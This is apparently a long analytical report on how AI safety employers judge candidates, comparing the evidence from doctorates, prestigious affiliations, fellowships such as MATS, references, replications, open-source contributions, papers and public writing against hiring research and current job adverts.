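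Comparing existing staff is even more misleading. If a company accepts people without a PhD only when their code is outstanding, and is less strict with people who have one, its staff without PhDs may well perform as well as the others, or better. This would not show that a PhD is worthless as evidence about applicants, because the company has already rejected everyone who had neither a PhD nor outstanding code. Drawing conclusions from Anthropic's mix of staff with and without doctorates has the same problem.

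Work tests lose predictive power in the same way. The people who pass a hard test all have good scores, and the small differences between those scores do little to predict who will do best. An employer that looks only at those people may decide that its test doesn't work, even though the test has already screened out weaker applicants.

### Hiring rounds at related non-profits

Something like this may have happened at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2018. Applicants for its research analyst jobs went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and 12 of them then began a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, plus one applicant who skipped the trial because their test results were so good. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that in most cases the team couldn't tell who would suit the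 job until about two months into the trial. Résumés hadn't been enough to tell either, since more than a hundred applicants had very strong ones.

Muehlhauser partly blames the tests. Open Philanthropy had borrowed some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These seemed fair and reliable but not much like the job. A new test that simulated assessing a grant was closer, but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. He also partly blames the job itself, because much of the work was so new to the organisation that nobody could show applicants a good example.

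*Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* examines credentials more directly. It covers a hiring round at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement for doing good as effectively as possible. Of 85 applicants, 35 attempted a trial task and eight passed it. Neither experience nor education clearly predicted who passed. A higher degree multiplied the odds of passing by an estimated 0.82, but the margin of error ran from 0.19 to 2.85, so a degree might have cut the odds by four-fifths or nearly tripled them. A commenter noted that another factor in the analysis, past work at a leading technology company, applied to only seven applicants. The round is good evidence that people with modest credentials can pass, but it only very weakly supports the claim that credentials don't matter.

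The Effective Altruism Foundation, a related non-profit, had 66 applicants for two posts. It read a later update of Schmidt and Hunter's review, in which work tests did far worse than in 1998, and gave its applicants a cognitive test as well as work tests. *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* and the discussion below it report the correlation between scores on the cognitive test and applicants' combined results on everything else up to the interviews. It was 0.19 for the research job and 0.79 for the operations job, but the second figure comes from only four people. With four people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

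Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, hired one of about 145 applicants for a research communication job. It used short written answers to narrow the pool to 24, a two-hour work test to narrow it to five, and an 11-hour trial to narrow it to two. A single hire can't show whether the scores predicted job performance.

These four accounts, like the figures from Mieux Donner, describe how people did at later stages of selection. None compares scores at hiring with performance in the job. The results can help employers decide which stages to keep, but a later stage can also be a poor predictor of who would do the job well.

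An employer needs performance records for about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. For a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 780, which is more than the estimated 600 people doing technical AI safety work in 2025. No single non-profit will be able to establish how well degrees predict performance from its own records. Several employers could pool their results, as the meta-analyses do, if they used similar tests and ratings.

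### From ordinary jobs to research

For now, AI safety employers mostly have to rely on evidence from other kinds of work. Some of it should transfer well. Sackett and colleagues conclude that the best methods are those designed for a particular job, and a research engineer's job includes many tasks that fit into a few hours, such as finding a bug or setting up an experiment. These methods are meant for applicants who already know something about the work, so they are less suitable for a training programme that takes beginners. Most of the studies also predate AI tools that can do much of a take-home test.

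Research itself is harder to sample. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when trying their hardest for a short time, from typical performance over a long period. They give the example of soldiers repairing a broken radio while an observer ticks off each step, which measures maximum performance. A four-hour research proposal also tests maximum performance. It may show whether someone can think of a good experiment, but not whether they will drop a failing project after five months or keep working on it for ten.

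The measure of success is also a problem. Sackett and colleagues accept that their findings concern supervisors' ratings of overall performance, which may miss things that matter. A supervisor can rate a researcher after a year, but it may take much longer to learn whether the research was useful. Supervisors may therefore give high ratings to people who are quick, pleasant and productive, whether or not they choose good problems. A test could predict those ratings well and still be poor at identifying people whose ideas turn out to matter.

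Unequal output makes the worked example less reliable too. The example assumes that performance follows a bell curve, with the best people moderately better than average. If a few researchers produce most of the important results, the value of a hiring method depends largely on whether it selects them, and a correlation across everyone hired may be a poor measure of that. In that case, the stakes are higher than the 28% in the table suggests, but a correlation of 0.33 doesn't show how often a work test would identify an exceptional researcher. Schmidt and Hunter say that their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work.

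Education may predict performance in research a little better than its 0.10 correlation with job performance implies. Schmidt and Hunter found that it predicted success in job training about twice as well, at 0.20, and AI safety researchers have to keep learning as models change. A PhD also provides evidence of how someone typically performs on research problems over several years, which no short test can. An employer who only counts the years or checks the certificate misses most of that evidence. Using it requires finding out what the student worked on, which projects they abandoned and why, and how much of the thinking was their own.

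## Affiliations, titles, fellowships and references as evidence

Finding out what a candidate did during a PhD takes time and expertise, so many employers look at where they did it instead. A well-known university, company or fellowship on a résumé means that somebody once chose this person over others. The employer then relies on that earlier judgement, which may or may not have been good.

### Borrowed judgement

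Between 2006 and 2008, the sociologist Lauren Rivera conducted 120 interviews at investment banks, law firms and management consultancies (Caplan 2011, *How Elite Firms Hire*). She found that the firms used educational credentials more than any other criterion to attract and screen applicants (Rivera 2011, *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion*). The journalist Tom Bartlett, quoted in Above the Law's *Is Educational Pedigree Overrated?*, explains that recruiters have stacks of résumés and assume that admissions offices at the top universities have already picked the best people.

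Schmidt and Hunter's formula gives a rough estimate of how informative admission to a selective programme is. Suppose a programme admits the top 3% of its applicants on a score that correlates 0.33 with performance in the employer's job. Those admitted will perform, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations better than the whole applicant pool. If the score measures something else and correlates only 0.10 with performance in that job, the advantage falls to 0.23. A programme that admits 20% on a score with the original 0.33 correlation has twice that advantage, at 0.46. A low admission rate is therefore weak evidence unless the employer knows what the programme selected for and who applied.

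A degree from a top university was not enough to pass the résumé screen at the firms Rivera studied. They also looked at how prestigious and intense an applicant's hobbies were, and treated these as evidence of character. *Entering the Elite* (Rivera, 2016) introduces her later book, in which she argues that applicants need money, contacts and cultural knowledge from their parents to display what these employers want. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) notes that highly selective private colleges in America have many more students from high-income families than from low-income ones. An employer that relies on these colleges' admissions decisions also passes on whatever advantage family money gave applicants in getting in.

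Luck matters most near the cut-off. The last person a programme admits and the first it rejects are probably about equally good, but only the one admitted can list the programme on their résumé for the rest of their career.

A job title reflects the judgement of whoever hired or promoted the person, but titles are hard to interpret because organisations use them so differently. A "head of research" may manage forty people at one organisation and none at another. Several AI companies call most of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", so a reader learns little from that title beyond where the person works.

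Relying on an earlier selector's judgment works best when that selector wanted the same qualities, had good information and chose recently. A non-profit that tests AI models can learn a lot from a similar non-profit's decision to hire someone last year and keep them, but much less from a university's decision to admit the same person at eighteen.

### When reviewers can see the name

Reading the candidate's work may not avoid these problems, because a prestigious name can also affect how people judge what they read.

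Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested whether reviewers at a computer science conference who could see authors' names and affiliations favoured prestigious authors over unknown authors with equally good papers. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, showed only one group the names and affiliations, and assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group. For 500 papers, they used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality.

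| Who wrote the paper | Effect on the odds of a positive review | Equivalent rise in quality | Chance of a positive review, if otherwise 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | × 2.10 | 0.92 standard deviations | 41% |
| A famous author | × 1.63 | 0.61 standard deviations | 35% |
| Someone at a top-50 university | × 1.58 | 0.57 standard deviations | 34% |

These figures may overstate the bias. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see author names bid for fewer papers and favoured top universities and companies, so the two groups worked under slightly different conditions. The measure of quality was also noisy, since two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If papers from Google tend to be better in ways that two reviewers can miss, this method counts some of that quality as bias.

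*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) held quality constant by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so affiliation could not explain a difference in how reviewers treated their names. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The main comparison used the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. Among them, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript showed only Inoua's name, 48% when it showed no name, and 23% when it showed only Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the figures and tables higher marks.

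The contrast between a Nobel laureate and a near-unknown is extreme, and one paper can't show how large the effect usually is. Huber and colleagues also found that reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were more lenient. In that group, his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant, although Smith kept his advantage. Job applicants can't count on the same leniency, because recruiters have to read whatever applications arrive.

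Affiliation alone may matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts with varied author universities and countries. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. Rating an abstract for a survey is less serious than deciding whether to publish a paper, which may explain some of the difference. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names. Those conferences may also differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the experiments.

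It can be reasonable for a reviewer to give weight to a name, because when two experts barely agree about a paper, the author's record is useful extra information. In hiring, though, the name has usually already helped the candidate through the résumé screen. If it then raises their mark on a work test, the employer has counted the same evidence twice and may think that two independent sources agree. Anonymous grading, as at Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving, prevents this.

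### What a fellowship adds to a name

AI safety fellowships are selective credentials, but they also give fellows a project that others can inspect and a mentor who has watched them work for months. Employers can therefore check the selectors' judgement against the work the fellow did after being selected.

MATS is the best-documented case. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (roughly 5%) received offers. A language model screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked the remaining applicants they wanted. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS asked applicants to submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who reached the coding test for experimental research had another three to five hours of work, and many mentors add their own interviews or tasks.

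Fellows then spend 12 weeks on research, and about three-quarters continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. An employer should therefore give more weight to a completed extension than to the original offer, because the fellow has passed a second selection based on research done in the programme.

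Anthropic (2026) advertises a four-month fellowship whose selection process starts with a reference check, followed by technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows mostly use public models and tools, and aim to publish a paper. More than 80% of one earlier cohort produced papers, which outsiders can read. In previous cohorts, between 25% and 50% of fellows received full-time offers from Anthropic.

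For Anthropic, the programme is in effect a long work trial. GovAI can use its fellowships in a similar way, since the same team recruits its fellows and its staff. Policy placement fellowships also let government offices and think tanks watch someone work. Other employers learn less from a fellowship than the host does. If Anthropic made no offer to a former fellow, another employer may not know whether Anthropic had doubts about them or had no vacancy on the right team. The fellow's mentor could usually explain.

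### Separating selection from training

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This could mean that the programme trains people well, or that it picks people who would have entered the field anyway. In a 2024 MATS report on the field's hiring needs, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that the programme's success depended largely on identifying the right people, because the skills take years to develop and the research phase then lasted only ten weeks. They found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

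Alumni credit MATS with improving both their skills and their credentials. *MATS alumni impact analysis* surveyed an earlier group about the hiring rounds they had been through. In that survey, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could easily recognise, and 8% said it had not helped them progress. MATS received 123 responses to a 2025 survey. Respondents mentioned better skills most often (32 times), but they also mentioned a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Former fellows who found good jobs were probably more likely to reply, and few people can say with confidence how their career would have gone without MATS.

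The exit-exam study by Clark and Martorell suggests a better method. MATS could compare the careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed, a year or two later. A large gap would reflect the effect of the programme and its name. Several programmes would probably need to pool their data, because each has few people near the cut-off. The results would still show only how much the programme helps borderline applicants, and its strongest fellows may gain much more or much less.

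An employer choosing among former fellows has little reason to care whether they gained their skills before the programme or during it. But it matters a great deal for applicants who just missed a place. If fellowships mainly select skilled people rather than train them, the best rejected applicants are nearly as good as the fellows, and an employer that ignores them misses good candidates.

Selection at MATS is imprecise. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what reviewers knew about fellows at the application stage with how mentors later rated them. This information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Each calculation covered fewer than 70 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is probably due to chance.

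A standard coding test did even worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that when each applicant who got in was paired with each who did not, the one who got in had the higher score in 70% to 78% of pairs. Among fellows, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or rely on it less. Range restriction weakens that conclusion, since weak coders seldom got in, but the data still suggest mentors should ignore small score differences among people who have already passed.

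### What employers told MATS

In their 2024 report, yams and colleagues drew on 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours. They sorted researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments quickly, "Connectors", who come up with new lines of research, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. They thought papers, code and fast test results were enough to identify a good Iterator, but spotting a Connector usually took weeks of conversation with several experts.

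By the time of MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025, employers valued close contact with a candidate most for hiring in general, so they rated calibrated references above even publications. They said that having worked with someone themselves gave them the same kind of evidence. Someone who worked on a five-author paper knows who had the idea, who fixed the experiment when it failed, and how much help the first author needed, none of which the paper itself shows.

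Employers learn a referee's standards from past recommendations. If a researcher has recommended six people and four turned out well, the employer has some idea how much weight to give the seventh recommendation. Referees who recommend people to close colleagues also have a reason to be careful, because those colleagues will soon stop listening if the people they recommend are weak. A professor who will never deal with the employer again can praise a weak student without that risk.

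The evidence for this ranking is weaker than its influence on the field might suggest. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, safety businesses, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, had founded organisations or managed hiring. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which summarises impressions without counting how many interviewees held each view. MATS also has a stake in the finding, because mentors' references are among the main things its fellows leave with. The finding may still be right, since people who have worked with a candidate plausibly know most about them. But the interviews record what employers trust, which may differ from what predicts performance.

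Interviewees also suggested a standard form on which mentors would rate each departing fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, and a four-week trial designed purely to assess people for jobs. The trial could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. In the same set of interviews, there was a complaint that three months is too short to recognise an independent researcher. These views could both be right if a month is enough to see whether someone works well within a particular team, but judging their independence takes longer. However, in Open Philanthropy's 2018 trials, the team usually needed about two months to tell who suited the job, so four weeks may be too short even to assess fit.

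Fellowships may also be poor evidence of the skills employers will need in future. Employers currently want Iterators, who can carry out an existing research plan, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. If the mentor supplies the research question, a 12-week fellowship shows how well the fellow can pursue it, but much less about whether they could have found a good question themselves.

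### Checking references against later ratings

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. Part of the gap must reflect experience, because people with such referees have often already worked in the field.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the others averaged 7.31. Adding this information to the application reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of the ratings. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. This fits employers' complaints about academic letters, but the sample is too small to prove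 much.

These results don't refute what employers told MATS, because the analysis recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote, how well they knew the applicant or whether the mentor trusted them. A calibrated reference depends on all of those. The results do count against the common shortcut of being impressed by a referee's employer without finding out what the referee thinks.

Mentors' ratings also have limits, which matters for the proposed standard form. Mentors at MATS already score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. The more likely explanation is that a mentor's overall impression influences every score, though good fellows may also be good at everything.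 Separate marks for taste and independence on the form may therefore only repeat the mentor's general opinion. Asking the mentor for an example of a decision the fellow made alone would probably be more useful.

### Whether fellowships have become a new credential

If employers trust insiders' opinions most, people unknown to insiders start at a disadvantage. Fellowships are the obvious way to become known, but they are selective too, and some effectively expect applicants to have done an easier programme first. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a common view of fellowships as a ladder, and refines it into a grid of stages and subjects, with MATS among the programmes at the top. On a ladder like this, each selector relies on the judgement of the one before, so someone who was lucky with their first application may gain three impressive affiliations that all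 depend partly on the same early decision.

The disadvantage may be greatest for mid-career people. Of the 25 interviews behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 were with experienced professionals making serious efforts to enter the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* finds hardly any entry routes designed for such people and recommends approaching promising candidates directly. It praises an event called Praxis, whose organisers looked up champion debaters and invited them without an application process. That does reach people outside the usual networks, but it still relies on other people's judgement, and debate judges assess debating skill rather than suitability for AI safety work.

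Another complaint is that employers rely on research fellowships when hiring for jobs that aren't research. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes select and train researchers, and that advocacy and management jobs then tend to go to former researchers as well. A selective research fellowship may be a good sign in someone who wants to run experiments, but it is weak evidence that they can manage a budget or persuade a hostile committee, because it didn't select for those skills.

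The programmes have some good replies. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes overlook, including technical people who have never worked in machine learning. Its winter 2027 fellows receive $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing, travel and visa costs, so they need far less family money than someone doing an unpaid project. MATS also encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts applicants who have failed several times.

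Insider references clearly improved applicants' chances, or at least went with things that did, but of the 189 applicants mentors wanted and ranked for summer 2026, about 140 (roughly three-quarters) had no referee at an AI safety organisation. A fellowship is also a quicker way than a doctorate for an outsider to gain a credential, and it gives them a referee whom employers may know.

Even a paid fellowship excludes people who can't leave a job or a family for three or four months. Anthropic requires fellows to be in the United States, Britain or Canada with permission to work there, and does not currently sponsor visas for them. A programme with only 120 places will also turn away capable people, however fairly it chooses.

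How much harm this does depends mainly on employers. If they treat a fellowship as one source of evidence and let other applicants take the same work test, people without one can still be hired. If they interview only former fellows, the fellowship effectively becomes an education requirement. To check whether its screening is too narrow, an employer could give its next work test to a random sample of the applicants it would normally screen out and have someone grade the answers without seeing names.

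## How technical teams judge code, replications, papers and public writing

A candidate whom nobody in the field knows can still show an employer their work. In technical AI safety, this is usually a replication, a contribution to shared software, a research paper or a piece of public writing. Each is evidence of different abilities, so an employer who assesses them together as "a portfolio" will miss much of that evidence.

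### Replications

Someone replicating a paper knows what results to aim for, and an assessor can compare their results with the published ones. Matching them is largely a test of debugging, because a program for training an AI model can contain a serious mistake and still run without an error message. The only symptom may be that the model learns badly. Finding the mistake can take weeks, so a finished replication is also evidence of persistence.

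An assessor can learn a lot from how someone replicated a complex system, because that person had to work out whatever the original paper left out. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) reproduced a well-known program that learned to play Atari games. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, they explain that papers about complex systems can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution.

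A replication doesn't show whether the candidate could have chosen a good question, because the original authors chose it. It may also take less skill than it seems to, since many researchers publish their code, and a candidate who downloads and reruns it has mostly shown that they can follow instructions. An assessor should compare the candidate's code with any public version, then ask what the paper left out and how the candidate filled the gap, since someone who did the work can usually answer.

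### Reading one replication closely

The side project described in *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper* (Rahtz, 2018) is a good example. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score, called its reward. Rahtz reproduced a paper in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a program using human feedback instead of an ordinary score. He says he had seen people recommend reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning, and thought this one would be interesting to try.

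The original method has three steps, which repeat:

1. The program acts, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will pick.
3. The program trains to get a high score from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. Its predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

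P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

An assessor might first consider how hard the paper is to replicate. This one is hard because two models learn at the same time and each depends on the other. If the program plays badly, the fault could lie in its trial-and-error learning, in the reward model or in the code that connects them. A careful replicator would test these separately. They could first train the program on the game's real score, without the reward model. If it still can't learn, the reward model isn't the cause. They could then replace the human with a few lines of code that always pick the clip with the higher real score. If the reward model can't learn to predict those simple choices, it has a fault of its own. Checks like these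 in a candidate's code or notes are good evidence that the candidate debugs methodically.

The next thing to look for is repeated runs. Rahtz warns that reinforcement learning is unstable, so the same experiment may need several runs before the result means much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* traces the problem to randomness in the test environments and variation in the methods. Suppose a faulty replication has a one-in-five chance of looking successful on each run. A candidate who runs it five times and shows only the best run has a 67% chance of producing a convincing graph. If they show all five runs and all five look good, luck is a very poor explanation, because a faulty replication would produce that result only about once in 3,000 attempts.

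The commit history can show how the candidate thinks. When each run takes hours, changing settings at random wastes days, so good researchers work out what might be wrong before they try again. An assessor may see this in a series of small changes, each with a stated reason. Rahtz also extended the original work, which, unlike a plain replication, gives a little evidence of how a candidate chooses questions.

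### Open-source contributions

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and propose changes to, through what are called pull requests. One of the project's maintainers reads the pull request, often asks for corrections, and merges it into the shared code if satisfied. A merged contribution has therefore passed a review by someone who would have to deal with the problems if the code were bad. It also shows that the candidate can work within a system they did not design, which a replication written from scratch does not.

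How much a merged pull request proves depends on the change. A corrected spelling mistake and a new method for splitting a training run across several machines both count as merged contributions. A maintainer may also have rewritten half of the final code. An assessor can check by reading the public discussion attached to the pull request, which shows what the candidate first proposed, what the reviewer objected to, and how the candidate responded. Reading it takes a few minutes and may reveal more about what the candidate is like to work with than an hour of interview questions.

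Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, once advised that anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library should expect the big safety labs to want to interview them straight away. Labs were very short of engineers then, so the advice may be too optimistic now. Employers still count this kind of work. In its job advert for *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, OpenAI accepts publications, open-source projects or important internal work as a research record. It also wants at least four years' experience in a field such as security research or testing AI systems by attacking them.

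Including internal work is sensible, because many good engineers have never been allowed to publish. An outside employer can't read that work, though. The candidate can describe the problem and their decisions without revealing secrets, but the assessor then has to rely on an interview or a former colleague.

### Original papers

An original paper gives evidence of how a candidate chooses problems, which code doesn't. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes the ability the company wants as moving from a vague question about a model's behaviour to a concrete experiment, and then deciding what the evidence supports. A good paper can show all of this, because the reader can see whether the question mattered, whether the experiment could have given an unwelcome answer, and whether the conclusion goes further than the results.

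It can be hard to tell from a paper who did the work. By convention in machine learning, the first author usually did the most and the last author supervised, but authors can share first place and supervisors vary in how much they contribute. Anthropic says all its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author, so neither a job title nor a doctorate reliably shows who led the work.

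Some papers include a statement of what each author did, which helps an assessor judge a candidate's contribution. Otherwise the assessor can ask the candidate which experiments failed, why the team chose one comparison over another, and what they would cut from the paper. Someone who joined the project late may know the results well and still struggle with these questions. Asking a co-author is better still, and is consistent with the weight that MATS's interviewees gave to references from people who had worked with a candidate.

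Acceptance at a good conference adds some information, but not much. In the reviewing experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, two reviewers who could not see the authors' names often disagreed about the same paper. An assessor who understands the subject may do better to read the paper and ignore where it appeared. Publication may also not be the employer's main aim. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, says in its *Research Lead* advert (2026) that publications are useful but that it measures success by whether AI labs and governments change what they do.

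### Public writing

Blog posts and long comments show how someone reasons when no co-author or supervisor is responsible for the argument. They can also show skills that are hard to see in papers, such as criticising other people's research. METR, which evaluates AI models, asks in its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert for people who reliably notice important but subtle limitations in methods. A post pointing out a real flaw in a published test of AI models is direct evidence of this skill. Apollo Research asks in its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert for a record of excellent scientific writing and for people who test alternative explanations before trusting a result.

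An assessor can trace one important claim in a post back to its evidence, and can also read the replies. An author who answers the best objection, or concedes it and corrects the post, gives useful evidence of how they would behave in a research meeting. Readership and upvotes are a much worse guide, since people also reward writing that is funny, alarming or on their side.

Public writing is weak evidence that the author can run an experiment. Many people can explain what is wrong with a study but could not build a better one. Writing is also the kind of work that someone else, or an AI model, could most easily have produced.

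### What employers say they want

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations for *Survey results*. The leaders strongly recommended doing work in public, including projects, posts, comments, videos and useful tools, because employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. For jobs other than technical research, several leaders also thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough background in AI to someone who was talented or had one to three years' relevant experience.

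Hiring managers similarly told BlueDot that they wanted a strong track record, built through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. The profiles BlueDot published describe a high standard, even though the project route could help people without credentials. The research lead is a recognised expert with publications and collaborators, and the engineer has shipped high-quality code in a demanding workplace and can help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. A three-month project would not show most of that.

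Both sources have serious limits. The 80,000 Hours findings come from a short newsletter that doesn't give the number of leaders behind each answer or separate technical organisations from policy ones. BlueDot's profiles are composites, so no single employer asked for exactly those people. The two may also have consulted some of the same organisations, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Both report what leaders say they value, which may differ from how they screen applicants even when the leaders are sincere.

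### What adverts require

Job adverts are a firmer statement of policy, though they can be confusing. Anthropic tells candidates that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. It says that about half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning and about half have PhDs. A physicist who joined straight after a doctorate could belong to both groups, so the figures don't show that half the staff joined without an academic background.

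Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* says that candidates don't need formal education credentials. The same page later requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The two statements are compatible if experience can fully replace the degree, but an applicant could easily read the second as withdrawing the first.

The contrast is sharper in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, for the team that handles the first and largest stage of model training. It lists a master's degree or PhD first among the qualifications, but under "Logistics" it accepts a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. An April 2026 copy, Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*, still lists the advanced degree, while the minimum is now a bachelor's or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience. Probably the team wrote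 the list and the company added its standard minimum, which would make the advanced degree a strong preference. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, but a cautious candidate without a master's might stop reading at the first one.

Google DeepMind's requirements vary by post, and the job title does not predict them well. For a senior safety scientist, DeepMind (2026) asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, plus at least one publication. For a research scientist studying the risk of losing control of AI, DeepMind (2026) asks for only a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) sets the same minimum. For an engineer working on safety defences, DeepMind prefers a PhD, equivalent practical experience or publications, so a good paper can substitute for the doctorate.

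OpenAI's requirements also vary by role. Its alignment team asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience, but OpenAI names no degree for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role and welcomes people who have never worked on safety. Smaller organisations say less about education. METR evaluates candidates mainly through work tests and asks for no degree, even from those who would lead a research programme. Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates for its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role and invites links to their work. Redwood Research lists skills but no degree for its *Member of Technical Staff* role. FAR.AI says candidates for its *Research Scientist* role may have a PhD or several years of research, and that it is excited by unconventional backgrounds.

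| Employer and post | Education | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Significant engineering experience; some work on AI research projects |
| Anthropic, pre-training | Master's or PhD listed; bachelor's or equivalent as minimum | Record of building complex systems |
| Google DeepMind, senior safety scientist | PhD or equivalent practical experience | Six years' experience; at least one publication |
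| Google DeepMind, loss-of-control scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | Two years' engineering; experience in frontier AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | Three years' experience; work with research teams |
| OpenAI, alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience | Strong engineering |
| OpenAI, agent safety | None stated | Demonstrated strength in engineering or research |
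| METR, researcher | None stated | Work tests; usually a trial in person |
| Apollo Research, scheming | No formal background needed | Take-home test of about 2.5 hours; three technical interviews |
| Redwood Research, technical staff | None stated | Machine learning and software engineering skills |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | PhD or several years' research, as one possible strength | 72-minute programming test; paid trial of up to a week |

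A job without a degree requirement can still be hard to get. For the loss-of-control post, DeepMind wants experience in frontier AI research and development, which is harder for most people to get than a bachelor's degree because only a few organisations can provide it. Adverts also leave "equivalent experience" undefined, so its meaning depends on who reads the application. An engineer might accept a difficult replication as equivalent to part of a doctorate, while a recruiter counting years of employment might ignore it.

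### Whether research leaders need a doctorate

People in the field have argued most about whether research leaders need doctorates. In 2023, critics of Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, complained that it had few senior machine-learning researchers. Its most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI. They compared this to the experience of a new PhD graduate, which they said was typically the minimum for a research scientist at a major AI lab. They acknowledged that some labs were flexible and that many staff without a doctorate in machine learning had one in mathematics or physics.

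Neel Nanda replied that many such requirements were just gatekeeping. He considered a PhD only a fair proxy for skill and said he would have notably more respect for someone who had spent four years at a top lab after an undergraduate degree than for a new PhD graduate. He argued that universities can be bad at teaching engineering and that many students have poor supervisors. Another participant, who had a PhD and had interviewed many engineers, said that all of a new graduate's code might have been rushed for one paper and then thrown away.

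Nanda agreed with part of the criticism. He thought Redwood should put more weight on machine-learning experience, particularly for its work on training models to withstand inputs designed to make them fail. He was less concerned about interpretability, where he thought conventional experience could even lead people to pursue unhelpful problems. He also accepted that some PhD students learn a great deal about choosing questions and setting a research agenda. The two sides disagreed more about how well a doctorate measures experience than about whether leaders need it.

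Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, said that people with PhDs tended to lead projects there because they were usually better at it, and that he would expect the same pattern if he assigned roles purely on ability. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that she knew of research engineers at DeepMind who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew of someone without a PhD who left Google Brain partly because it was restrictive and went on to lead a team elsewhere. Shah and Barnes could both be right. If engineers without doctorates seldom get to lead projects, a company will have little evidence of how well they would do it, much like Spence's employer who never hires anyone below the threshold.

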